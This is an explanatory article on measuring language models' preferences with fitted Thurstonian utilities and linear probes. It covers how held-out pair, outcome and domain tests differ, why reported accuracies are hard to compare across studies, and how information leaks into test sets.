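# Testing language model utilities on outcomes and domains they were not fitted to

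## Fitted utilities and three kinds of held-out test

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When asked which of two outcomes it would prefer, a chat model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o will usually name one. Over several thousand such questions, its answers are fairly orderly, in that an outcome that beats a strong rival tends to beat weaker ones too. Researchers summarise the answers by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to pick the outcome with the higher number. The term comes from decision theory, where a utility function represents an agent's preferences numerically, with U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Using the term does not imply that the model feels pleasure or follows utilitarian ethics.

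The fitting procedure adjusts utilities until they reproduce the choices they came from, so it isn't very impressive when they do. It matters more whether they also predict choices in comparisons the researchers never asked for, including those that involve an outcome missing from their list or a whole subject the list doesn't cover. Researchers call all three kinds of test "held-out", although they need different methods and support quite different claims.

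### Collecting the choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that most later studies borrow. They wrote 500 one-line outcomes, among them receiving a horse, receiving a pet parrot, the United States adopting a national carbon tax and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they showed a language model two outcomes as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, with no option for "neither" or "I don't mind".

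One answer per pair would be a poor measurement, because a language model's output is partly random and the same question can get different answers. Models also tend to favor options in a particular position, and some pick "A" whichever outcome is listed there. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question 20 times, 10 in each order, and use an outcome's share of the 20 answers as its choice probability. Suppose the horse wins 9 times out of 10 when it is option A and 7 out of 10 when it is option B. Its choice probability against the other outcome is 16/20, or 0.80. A language model that always answered "A" would give each outcome 10 of the 20 answers, so the pair would be recorded as a tie.

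They argue that picking the same letter in both orders should count as a tie, because that is how a language model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B, and across many language models the utilities fitted better after averaging over both orders. The better fit is good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence that the models are expressing indifference, since a position bias that only shows when two options are close would probably produce much the same pattern.

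Studies differ in how they ask about each pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports 10 queries for each of the 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used four wordings of each question and both orders. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used tasks for the language model to carry out as outcomes, and randomly assigned each pair to one order so that position favours no task on average.

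Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them. They began with a random set in which each outcome was compared with two others, fitted utilities, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. They always drew the evaluation pairs at random, so their scores describe performance on typical pairs, which are easier to predict than the adaptively chosen pairs because those are mostly near-ties.

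### From choices to a scale

To turn choice probabilities into utilities, most of these studies use a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random quantity, U(o), which follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). On each occasion the chooser in effect draws a value for x and a value for y and picks the larger. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two draws are independent, so the difference U(x) − U(y) is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x is the probability that this difference is above zero:

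P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the area under the bell to the left of a given point.

If the horse has mean 1.0 and the parrot has mean 0.2, each with variance 0.5, the gap between the means is 0.8 and the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The predicted probability of choosing the horse is then Φ(0.8), about 0.79, which is close to the 16 wins out of 20 above. If both variances were 2 instead, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.4), about 0.66. A large variance thus represents an outcome on which the answers are inconsistent.

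Fitting is a search for the means and variances that make the observed answers most probable. The search maximises the likelihood, which is a product with one factor for each answer collected. Each outcome has a mean and a variance, so 500 outcomes require fitting 1,000 numbers. The mean μ(o) is the fitted utility of outcome o, and the rest of the literature mostly uses these means.

All this assumes that the choices reflect one ordering and that departures from it are noise. Chawla and colleagues dispute this. They tested a property that any model with identically distributed noise must have: if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those rates. In nearly every dataset, seven open-weight language models broke this rule more than sampling error can explain.

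The result doesn't apply directly to the formula above, which lets each outcome have its own variance. If x, y and z have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 63% of the time, but x beats z only 75% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the means put the three outcomes in a single order. They also give a cycle of majority choices, which no assignment of means can produce. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

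### The arbitrary zero and unit

The means enter the formula only through their differences, so adding 5 to every mean leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 3 also changes nothing, because the 3s cancel. The data therefore fix neither the zero point of the scale nor its unit. Gilg and colleagues describe each fit as identifiable "only up to an affine transform", meaning up to a shift and a stretch.

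This is still more than a ranking provides. A ranking survives any distortion that keeps the order, whereas here the size of a gap has a meaning, because larger gaps go with more lopsided choices. (How large a gap a given probability implies does depend on the assumption of normal noise.)

Researchers set the zero and the unit by convention. Chawla and colleagues, who use a logistic curve instead of the normal one, make the scores sum to zero. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a Thurstonian model with every standard deviation fixed at 1. On that scale, the horse and the parrot would score about 1.41 and 0.28. Their difference is now divided by √2, so the probability is still Φ(0.8).

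A utility of 1.0 in one fit can't be compared with a utility of 1.0 in another until someone links the two scales, usually through comparisons that span both sets of outcomes. A utility of zero doesn't mean that the language model is indifferent to an outcome, and a negative utility doesn't mean that it would rather the outcome didn't happen.

### Why an unseen outcome needs a rule

If the kayak, another of the 500 outcomes, never came up in a question, the answers couldn't determine its score. The likelihood has one factor for each answer, and each factor contains only the parameters of the two outcomes in that question, so the kayak's mean and variance would appear in none of them. The likelihood would be the same whether its mean were −10 or +10. A prior that pulls all scores towards zero would give the kayak a score, but every other absent outcome would get the same one.

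The limitation comes from giving each outcome its own free parameters, so collecting more answers about the other outcomes doesn't help. Predicting the kayak's utility requires a rule that computes it from something known about the kayak, such as its description. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives a simple version of such a rule for predicting human choices. A fixed language encoder turns each option into a list of numbers, and the utility is a weighted sum of that list. The fitting procedure learns one set of weights for all options, so the rule can compute a utility for any option with a written description, even one nobody has compared.

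The list of numbers can also come from inside the language model that made the choices. While it reads a text, a language model computes a long series of internal values, its activations. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the activations for one position in the text at one layer of the network are 5,376 numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of such activations plus a constant,

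μ̂ = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations (no longer an outcome), w the list of weights, b the constant and μ̂ the predicted utility. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines probes as classifiers, which use the same weighted sums to sort inputs into categories. Here the output is a point on a scale.

To train a probe, researchers first fit utilities to the choices in the ordinary way, then find the weights that best recover those utilities from the activations. A probe on Gemma has 5,377 adjustable numbers, regardless of the number of outcomes. With 500 outcomes, it could usually match every fitted utility exactly, even if the activations carried no real information about preference. A close match on the training outcomes is therefore no evidence that the activations carry such information, and researchers have to test the probe on outcomes they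 left out of training.

### Leaving out a pair, an outcome or a domain

This example uses six outcomes from two domains, where a domain is a group of outcomes on one subject. Three are gifts (the horse, the kayak and the parrot), and three are policies (a national carbon tax, a rise in interest rates and a law that lets AIs own property). They form 15 pairs, of which three contain only gifts, three contain only policies, and nine contain one of each.

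For a **held-out pair test**, the researcher sets aside the answers for one pair, such as the kayak against the carbon tax, and fits utilities to the other 14. Each outcome still appears in four of those pairs, so both get a utility, and the Thurstonian formula predicts the missing choice. This test needs no probe. Success supports the claim that the language model's choices among these six outcomes follow roughly one ordering and that the utilities capture it. Mazeika and colleagues define a utility model's accuracy this way and report 92.0% for GPT-4o.

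Results on held-out pairs support claims only about the kinds of choices those pairs contain. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies, so their held-out pairs test the ordering within each domain but not choices across domains, such as between a policy and an animal. Success on these pairs also does not establish that the utilities predict behaviour outside the forced choice. Zhou and Ackerman also told language models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome to the one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

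In a **held-out outcome test**, the researcher removes all five pairs that include the parrot. The ten remaining pairs are enough to fit utilities for the other five outcomes. The researcher trains a probe on those five, runs the parrot's description through the language model, and uses the probe to predict the parrot's utility. The answers about the parrot serve only to check that prediction. In a real experiment, Gilg and colleagues trained probes on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to choose a setting of the training procedure, and kept a separate 1,000 for testing. Success on this test supports a stronger claim, that a rule learned from some outcomes extends to others of a familiar kind. Familiarity makes the test easier, though, because the horse and the kayak are still in the training data. A probe that registered only "this is a gift" would place the parrot near them and probably do quite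 well.

A **held-out domain test** removes all three policies from the training data, leaving only the three gift pairs. (Three outcomes are too few to train a probe; real domains contain hundreds.) Recognising a gift no longer helps, so the probe can succeed only if the same pattern in the activations rises and falls with utility among both gifts and policies. A good result therefore supports the claim that the predictor has picked up something related to preference that isn't tied to the subjects it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic.

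The difference between the last two scores is also informative. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) uses this kind of difference to study how language models represent idioms. It trains a probe on one topic, then scores it on new examples from that topic and on examples from other topics. A much higher score on the training topic means that topic information was helping the probe, while roughly equal scores mean that it mattered little.

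### Scoring the predictions

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the language model chose the outcome with the higher predicted utility. If a comparison is repeated, the model's choice is the outcome it picked more than half the time. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores margins, so an outcome picked 11 times out of 20 counts the same as one picked 20 times out of 20. It also depends on which pairs are in the test, since a set full of near-ties will lower even an excellent predictor's score.

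The other common measure is Pearson r, the linear correlation between predicted and fitted utilities across outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Adding a constant to either set of utilities, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves r unchanged, which is useful because the zero and unit of utilities are arbitrary. But r compares predictions with fitted utilities, which are estimated from a limited number of answers, while accuracy compares predictions with the choices directly.

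The two can differ greatly when a domain is new. For example, the fitted utilities might be 1.0 for the horse, 0.6 for the kayak and 0.2 for the parrot, and 0.4 for the carbon tax, −0.4 for AI property rights and −0.9 for the interest rate rise. A probe could predict the gifts' utilities perfectly but put every policy exactly 2 units too high. Among the policies, r would be 1 and the probe would order all three pairs correctly. Of the nine pairs that set a gift against a policy, it would get only the parrot against the carbon tax right.

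## Predicting new comparisons between familiar outcomes

Most published checks on fitted utilities use held-out pairs. Scores above 90% are common, but how impressive they are depends a lot on which pairs the test contains.

### One list of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. Each fit used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs, so each outcome was compared with an average of about 36 of the other 499. The conference version of the paper doesn't give the number of test pairs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for GPT-4o's 92.0%.

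A control applied the same procedure to a simulated chooser that answered "A" or "B" at random. The fitted utilities were 50.3% accurate on held-out pairs, which is about chance. The procedure adjusts 1,000 numbers, so it could easily fit spurious patterns in the training answers, but this result shows that such patterns don't help predict answers on new pairs.

More capable language models had higher held-out accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that preferences become more coherent as language models grow. That is probably part of the explanation, but more capable models are also more decisive. The average share of answers that goes to the favoured outcome of a pair has an even higher correlation with MMLU, 0.87. This share is 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser,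 which is about what 20 coin flips per pair would give.

When a language model is decisive, the test set contains few near-ties, which are the pairs that utilities most often get wrong. Two language models with equally consistent orderings could therefore differ in accuracy because one answers more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues also found fewer preference cycles in more capable language models, which supports their reading, although near-ties also make cycles more likely.

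### Order and wording

Part of the accuracy comes from asking each question in both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever was listed as option A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. It seems to trade cars against money quite sensibly, with $3,000 near the break-even point. But a researcher who asked the $3,000 question in only one order would record a unanimous preference for whichever outcome came first, and would then fit the utilities to a strong preference that doesn't exist.

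Some of the gain that Mazeika and colleagues found from averaging the two orders may come from an easier test rather than better utilities. If the test choices also come from a single order, some of them depend on position, which utilities can't predict. Averaging the two orders removes those choices from the test as well as cleaning up the data used for fitting.

Held-out pairs also use the same template as the training pairs, so success on them doesn't show that the utilities would stay similar if the wording changed. Mazeika and colleagues tested this separately for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They refitted the utilities after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options, or placing the question after a long software-engineering log. The refitted utilities correlated strongly with the originals. This is good evidence that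 the broad ordering is stable, but weaker evidence about the order of outcomes with similar utilities, because many of those could swap places without lowering the correlation much.

### Four domains with separate scales

Zhou and Ackerman report the most detailed results on held-out pairs. They tested seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and fitted a separate utility scale for each model in each of four domains. In three domains, an outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given religion. The fourth contains US policy proposals. They set aside a fixed 5% of the pairs in each domain for testing and chose the training pairs adaptively from the other 95%. They required at least 85% accuracy on these held-out pairs before using a set of utilities in their main experiment. All 28 sets passed, with a mean accuracy of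 94.4%.

| Domain | Outcomes | Held-out pairs | Mean accuracy | Range across seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 701 | 98.6% | 97.6–100.0% |
| Animals | 156 | about 600 | 93.7% | 91.6–95.9% |
| Countries | 150 | about 560 | 93.4% | 89.1–95.2% |
| Policies | 136 | 459 | 92.1% | 88.9–95.8% |

With 459 test pairs, an accuracy near 92% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between individual language models may be due to chance. The religion domain's lead is too large and too consistent to be sampling error.

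A likely reason is that most choices between religion outcomes can be predicted by picking the one that saves more lives, without knowing the language model's attitude to any religion. Within a single religion, species or nationality, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. For all seven language models, the three highest-ranked religion outcomes each save 1,000 people and the three lowest each save one.

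The same rule should do fairly well for countries, where the top three outcomes always save 60 people and the bottom three save one. But the range of numbers is narrower there, so differences between countries can more easily outweigh differences in number. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility rises roughly with the logarithm of the quantity, and on a logarithmic scale the distance from 1 to 60 is only about 60% of the distance from 1 to 1,000. For animals, the rule fails on some basic comparisons. For example, Qwen3.6 Plus has one human among its top three animal outcomes and 60 cockroaches among its bottom three.

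Zhou and Ackerman don't report how well the bigger-number rule alone would score, so we don't know exactly how much of the accuracy comes from it. Scoring only the held-out pairs with equal numbers on both sides, such as 60 Kenyans against 60 Russians, would be a useful check. Choices in those pairs depend entirely on how the language model ranks the groups, which is the part of the ranking that worries people.

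Accuracy is still 92.1% in the policy domain, where the outcomes contain no numbers of lives for the method to use. This is the best evidence in the study that the method works without a built-in quantity. However, simply ordering the policies from left to right politically might also predict many of these pairs correctly. Five of the seven language models rank a total ban on abortion last, and five rank an expansion of the Child Tax Credit in their top three.

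This doesn't make the accuracies wrong, since a held-out pair test checks whether one ordering fits the choices, and "more lives are better" is an ordering. But the 98.6% accuracy on religions is very weak evidence of how well the utilities capture the finer comparisons between religions.

### Why accuracies from different studies don't compare

Suppose a set of utilities predicts 98% of clear choices and 60% of near-ties. If 10% of the test pairs are near-ties, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or 94.2%. If 40% are near-ties, its accuracy falls to 82.8%. This mix depends largely on the study's list of outcomes. Random pairs from a list that includes both $500,000 and an asteroid strike will include many clear choices, while random pairs of moderate tax proposals would include few.

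Choosing training pairs adaptively also affects accuracy. In each round, Mazeika and colleagues look for pairs that are among the closest 10% in current utility and whose outcomes are among the 20% with the fewest comparisons so far. Close pairs are more useful because comparing outcomes with very different utilities rarely changes the ranking. They report higher accuracy than with random selection for the same number of questions, so two studies that ask equally many questions can differ in accuracy solely because of how they chose pairs.

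Even perfect utilities would mispredict some near-ties, because the recorded choices are noisy. If a language model's true probability of choosing the horse over the kayak is 55%, then in 20 independent answers the kayak will win the majority about 25% of the time, and the two will tie about 16% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman reduced this noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the answers, to zero. The language model then gives its most likely answer every time, so a 55% lean toward the horse, whichever option is listed first, is recorded as a unanimous preference. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most experiments, which keeps the randomness. The two studies therefore report accuracy at predicting slightly different things.

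*How AI Systems Think About Education* reports a similar accuracy, 92.79% for GPT-5.1, but measures it on the same pairs used to fit the utilities. Its 144 scenarios describe how an AI might behave in teaching, and the fitted utilities reproduce the model's choices in 9,554 of 10,296 pairs. The paper describes no split into training and test data. Testing on the fitted pairs probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, since the fit had 36 pairs for each number it estimated, compared with about nine for Mazeika and colleagues, but only a held-out test could confirm this.

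The education study also shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on the treatment of ties. GPT-5.1 split its ten answers evenly on 1,018 pairs. If every tie counted as an error, accuracy couldn't exceed 90.1%, which is below the reported figure, so the scoring must have counted at least 276 ties as correct. The utilities predicted 97.5% of the untied pairs correctly if half the ties were counted as correct, and 92.0% if all of them were. Another figure in the study, that 82.1% of pairs showed a clear preference, would imply even more ties.

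The way its list was built also makes many comparisons easy to predict. The 144 scenarios come from 48 educational principles, each with one version that embodies the principle, one neutral version and one that contradicts it. In 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs, or 22% of the total, a scenario that follows a principle is paired with one that violates a principle. GPT-5.1's utility was highest for automatic adaptation for visual impairment and lowest for portraying Western culture as superior, so predicting its choice between those two is a weak test.

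### The citizen-assembly test

One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues can be mistaken for a test on unseen outcomes. They wanted to replace a language model's preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent a population. They simulated the assembly by having Llama-3.3-70B answer each question as six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the assembly's distribution of votes. On test questions, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

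In the abstract, they say the result "generalizes to new scenarios". The test questions were new, but they almost certainly used outcomes that had also appeared in training. The dataset has 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, split into 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing. Each question contains two outcomes, so an average outcome appears in about 68 questions, of which about 55 (2 × 10,196 / 373) are in the training set. An outcome would be new at test time only if all of its questions landed in the test set. With a random split, the probability of that for an average outcome is about 0.2 to the power of 68, which is effectively zero.

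A researcher could answer the 2,550 test questions without a language model by fitting one utility to each of the 373 outcomes from the assembly's training votes and using the differences between those utilities. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how accurate this method would be. If it also reached about 90%, the experiment would give no reason to think that the fine-tuned language model had learned anything beyond the assembly's ranking of those particular outcomes.

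The fine-tuning may still have generalised. Unlike the table, Llama-3.1-8B can read the description of a new outcome, and it may well have learned something general about the assembly's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also point to a visible reduction in political bias, measured on US policy proposals. That could be evidence of wider generalisation if those proposals were absent from the 373 training outcomes, but they don't report the overlap. A clean test would keep every question about some outcomes out of training, then compare the language model's choices on those questions with the assembly's.

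### From choices to effort

In Zhou and Ackerman's sponsored writing competition, utilities that accurately predicted a language model's choices did not predict its effort. For each of 8,400 pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations, the model wrote one text with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking as the incentive and one with an outcome from the bottom third. More than half of the pairs tied, and the texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce more wins, and the incentives for preferred outcomes did no better than a neutral prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital.

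The judges, which were also language models, seem to have been able to detect differences in quality, and the writers seem to have had room to improve, because text written when the researchers simply urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time. The writers also didn't ignore the sponsor's promise entirely, since text written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with text written for a competition with no sponsor. But those harmful causes were the same for every model, and Zhou and Ackerman picked them as causes that training had probably taught language models to avoid. The individual rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, had no detectable effect on quality.

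Fitted utilities seem to carry over somewhat better to choices in a different format. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

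## How to design a test on unseen outcomes

An outcome that wasn't in any of the questions has no fitted utility, so researchers have to predict its utility with a rule such as a linear probe. Economists faced much the same problem in the early 1970s, when they tried to forecast demand for products that didn't exist yet.

### A precedent from economics

Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, wanted to forecast how many commuters would use BART, a rail system then under construction in the San Francisco area. Nobody had chosen BART yet, so he couldn't estimate its utility directly from past choices. Instead, he computed the utility of each way of travelling from attributes such as cost and waiting time. He estimated how much weight people put on each attribute from the trips they already made, then used the same weights to compute a utility for BART. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis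 of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) is an early statement of the statistical method.

In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden recalls that his team forecast BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But he adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, which would raise the BART forecast, and how many would keep using buses, which would lower it. The two errors may have largely cancelled out.

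BART was a single new alternative, so researchers could check the forecast against only one market share. A researcher testing a language model can hold out hundreds of outcomes and check each one, which makes it much easier to spot when a forecast looks accurate only because its errors happened to cancel out.

### Two ways to train the predictor

Suppose each outcome i has a list of features x_i, which could be a language model's activations or a text encoder's representation of the outcome's description. A linear predictor predicts its utility as μ̂_i = w · x_i + b. There are two common ways to find the weights w.

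Gilg and colleagues work in two stages, first fitting the utilities μ_i and then using ridge regression, which finds the w and b that minimise

Σ_i (μ_i − w · x_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

The sum adds up the squared prediction errors on the training outcomes. The ridge penalty α‖w‖² is a constant α times the sum of the squared weights, and it keeps a predictor with thousands of weights from fitting noise too closely.

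The ridge penalty mostly shrinks weights along axes where the training activations vary little, which are the weights that noise distorts most. If s is the sum of squared deviations of the activations along a principal axis, the penalty multiplies the weight along that axis by s/(s + α), where α is the penalty strength. With α = 1,000, the penalty leaves 90% of the weight along an axis with s = 9,000 and about 1% along an axis with s = 10.

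The training outcomes can't be used to choose the penalty α, because the fit to them is always best with no penalty. Gilg and colleagues therefore chose α on separate tasks, and its exact value made little difference. For one layer of Gemma, the correlation on those tasks was 0.865 with α at 1,000, 0.870 at 4,642 and 0.862 at 21,544.

Mazeika and colleagues skip the separate fit and train linear probes directly on the choices. One weighted sum of the activations gives the mean of an outcome's utility and another gives its variance. With a ridge penalty added, this approach minimises

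−Σ_(i,j) [ p_ij ln P̂_ij + (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − P̂_ij) ] + α‖w‖²

Here p_ij is the share of answers in which the language model chose i over j, and P̂_ij is the probability that the Thurstonian formula gives for the predicted means and variances.

Direct training handles extreme outcomes better than a two-stage regression does. If an asteroid strike loses every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its utility falls, so the fitted value depends on where the software stops or on any prior. The two-stage regression is then fitted to this fairly arbitrary number, and because it squares the errors, one such outcome can pull the weights away from values that suit the others. In direct training, a predicted utility of −8 for the asteroid scores almost the same as −4, since both imply that it nearly always loses. Direct training also gives more weight to outcomes with more comparisons, while the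 simple regression above gives a utility based on two comparisons the same weight as one based on forty.

The two-stage method is faster because ridge regression has an exact solution, which helps when a researcher wants to try dozens of layers. Its data is also harder to split incorrectly. The regression is trained on outcomes, so setting some aside automatically gives a test on held-out outcomes. Direct training uses pairs, so a random split tests the predictor only on held-out pairs, even though the predictor could have handled new outcomes. Gilg and colleagues did not try other probing methods, so it isn't clear how much the choice of objective affects results.

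### Splitting by outcome

If a researcher holds out 100 of 500 outcomes, the 124,750 possible pairs fall into three groups.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Utilities to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old–old | 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 | 64% | None |
| Old–new | 400 × 100 = 40,000 | 32% | One |
| New–new | 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 | 4% | Both |

Biologists who predict which proteins interact make the same distinction. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction*, for example, reports separate scores for test pairs with both, one or neither of their proteins in the training data.

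The training set should contain only old–old pairs. New–new pairs then test whether the predictor can order outcomes from their descriptions alone. Old–new pairs are a much easier test, because someone who knew nothing about the new outcomes could guess that an old outcome wins if it ranks in the top half of the old outcomes and loses otherwise. If the choices follow a single ordering, an old outcome at the 90th percentile beats a random new one about 90% of the time, and one at the 60th percentile about 60% of the time. Averaged over all the old outcomes, this guess is right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 80% is therefore unimpressive on old–new pairs but quite good on new–new pairs, where the same strategy gets 50%.

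This weakness has misled people in practice. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) studied models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. Very simple baselines that used only the protein did about as well as state-of-the-art models. When the test set gave each drug and each protein roughly equal numbers of positive and negative associations, such baselines fell close to chance.

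Ahmadian and colleagues prefer this kind of balancing to holding out drugs and proteins entirely, which they consider too restrictive. Some biological models need the network of known associations to work, and removing every shared item leaves little data. Neither problem is serious for language model utilities, because a linear probe needs only the outcome's description and researchers can collect more comparisons between two new outcomes if they want them.

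Old–new pairs are still worth reporting separately because they reveal errors that new–new pairs can't. A ridge penalty tends to pull predictions towards the average. If a new outcome has a utility of 2.0 but the probe predicts 1.2, it may still rank correctly among the other new outcomes, because their predictions have shrunk too. But it will wrongly rank below an old outcome with a fitted utility of 1.5.

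It's best to choose the held-out outcomes before collecting the choices, so that you can sample enough pairs in which both outcomes are held out. With 100 held-out outcomes, a random sample of 8,965 pairs, the number Mazeika and colleagues collected, would include only about 356 such pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't fully make up for having few held-out outcomes, because one badly predicted outcome can cause errors in up to 99 of the 4,950 comparisons between them. A correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90 with 100 test outcomes and about 0.83 to 0.87 with 1,000, the number in Gilg and colleagues' test set.

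A researcher with 500 outcomes can divide them into five groups of 100 and hold out each group in turn, so that every outcome is used for both fitting and testing. Another option is to repeat a random split. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* averages over ten runs, each with a different partition. Comparing the runs also shows how much the score depends on which items are held out.

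### How information leaks into the test

Leakage occurs when information about the held-out outcomes reaches the predictor during training. Splitting the data by outcome prevents the most obvious kind of leakage, but several others remain.

If a researcher fits all 500 utilities together before splitting the outcomes, choices about the held-out outcomes affect the training utilities. Suppose the kayak is in the training set and the parrot is held out. If the model happens to choose the kayak over the parrot a few times too often, the kayak's fitted utility will be slightly too high and the parrot's slightly too low. The error in the parrot's test value is then linked to an error in the training data.

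Gilg and colleagues ran a check that gives some idea of how much the utilities depend on which other outcomes are in the fit. They removed each of their five source datasets in turn, along with every comparison involving its tasks, and refitted the utilities of the remaining tasks. The correlations between the new and original utilities ranged from 0.931 to 0.990. This suggests that the other outcomes in a fit can affect the utilities, although some of the change must come from having fewer comparisons. The check doesn't show whether joint fitting makes a probe look better or worse.

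The remedy is to fit the training utilities only to pairs of old outcomes, and to fit the held-out utilities to pairs of new outcomes in a separate run. The two scales will have different zeros and units, but this doesn't affect Pearson r. Gilg and colleagues do something similar, training on one measurement run and testing on an independent run with separate tasks. If the score is accuracy in predicting choices between new outcomes, the held-out outcomes don't need fitted utilities.

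Reworded duplicates are a more obvious problem. If "You receive a kayak" is in the training set and "Someone gives you a kayak" is in the test set, the predictor only has to recognise the kayak. A modest number of duplicates can affect many comparisons. If 20 of 100 held-out outcomes have a reworded duplicate in the training set, 1,790 of the 4,950 new–new pairs (36%) include at least one of those 20.

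Large collections of real prompts are likely to contain looser duplicates as well. Gilg and colleagues also measured preferences while the language model played various characters, and four of the tasks they list as these characters' favourites begin with "give me a response to". The rest of each prompt is different, but a random split could easily put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

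Splitting by source can still leave near-duplicates on both sides of the split. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* confirms that its training and test items come from different articles, but acknowledges that some training items might paraphrase test items. A better remedy is to compute the similarity of every pair of descriptions with a text encoder, read the closest matches, and keep each cluster of near-duplicates on one side of the split.

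Outcomes that differ only in a quantity should also be held out together. A predictor trained on two of Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes for the same religion, such as saving one life and saving 1,000, could estimate the utility of saving a number in between without knowing anything general about the language model's preferences. To test prediction for a new religion, the researcher should hold out every quantity for that religion.

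Finally, researchers shouldn't use the test set to choose settings. With 500 outcomes, a researcher might train on 320, use 80 to choose the penalty and the layer, and test on the remaining 100. Mazeika and colleagues plot each language model's highest test accuracy across layers, so they used the test data to choose the layer. This inflates the results, though probably not by much if neighbouring layers score similarly.

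### Predicting utility from a quantity

Mazeika and colleagues use a much simpler predictor when an outcome is an amount of something, such as a number of lives or years of healthy life. For N units of a good X, they fit the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

This predicts utility from one described attribute, the quantity. The slope a_X determines how quickly utility rises, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. If a_X is 0.5 and b_X is 1, then 10 units have a utility of about 2.15 and 100 units about 3.30, and each further tenfold increase adds about 1.15.

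"Utility Engineering" uses utility curves to calculate exchange rates, by finding amounts of two goods that have equal utility. From these rates, it reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The curves' often very close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mazeika and colleagues drop a good from the exchange-rate analysis if its curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. The exchange-rate plots therefore show only goods that passed. The filter is sensible, since an exchange rate from a badly fitting curve would mean little, but it doesn't specifically test for a logarithmic shape. Any good whose utilities all lie within 0.4 of each other would pass, even if they had no relation to quantity, because a flat line could fit them with an error of at most 0.04.

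They also don't describe holding out any quantities. They appear to judge each curve on the same utilities they fitted it to, so the close fit shows that a logarithm summarises those utilities well, but not that it predicts new ones. An easy test would be to fit the curve to 1, 10 and 100 units and predict the utility of 1,000.

Such a test would matter for the exchange rates because small errors in utility become large errors in quantity. Solving the curve for N gives N = exp((U − b)/a). An error of 0.22 in utility, about the typical size the filter allows, therefore changes the estimated quantity by a factor of about 1.6 if a is 0.5 and about 3 if a is 0.2.

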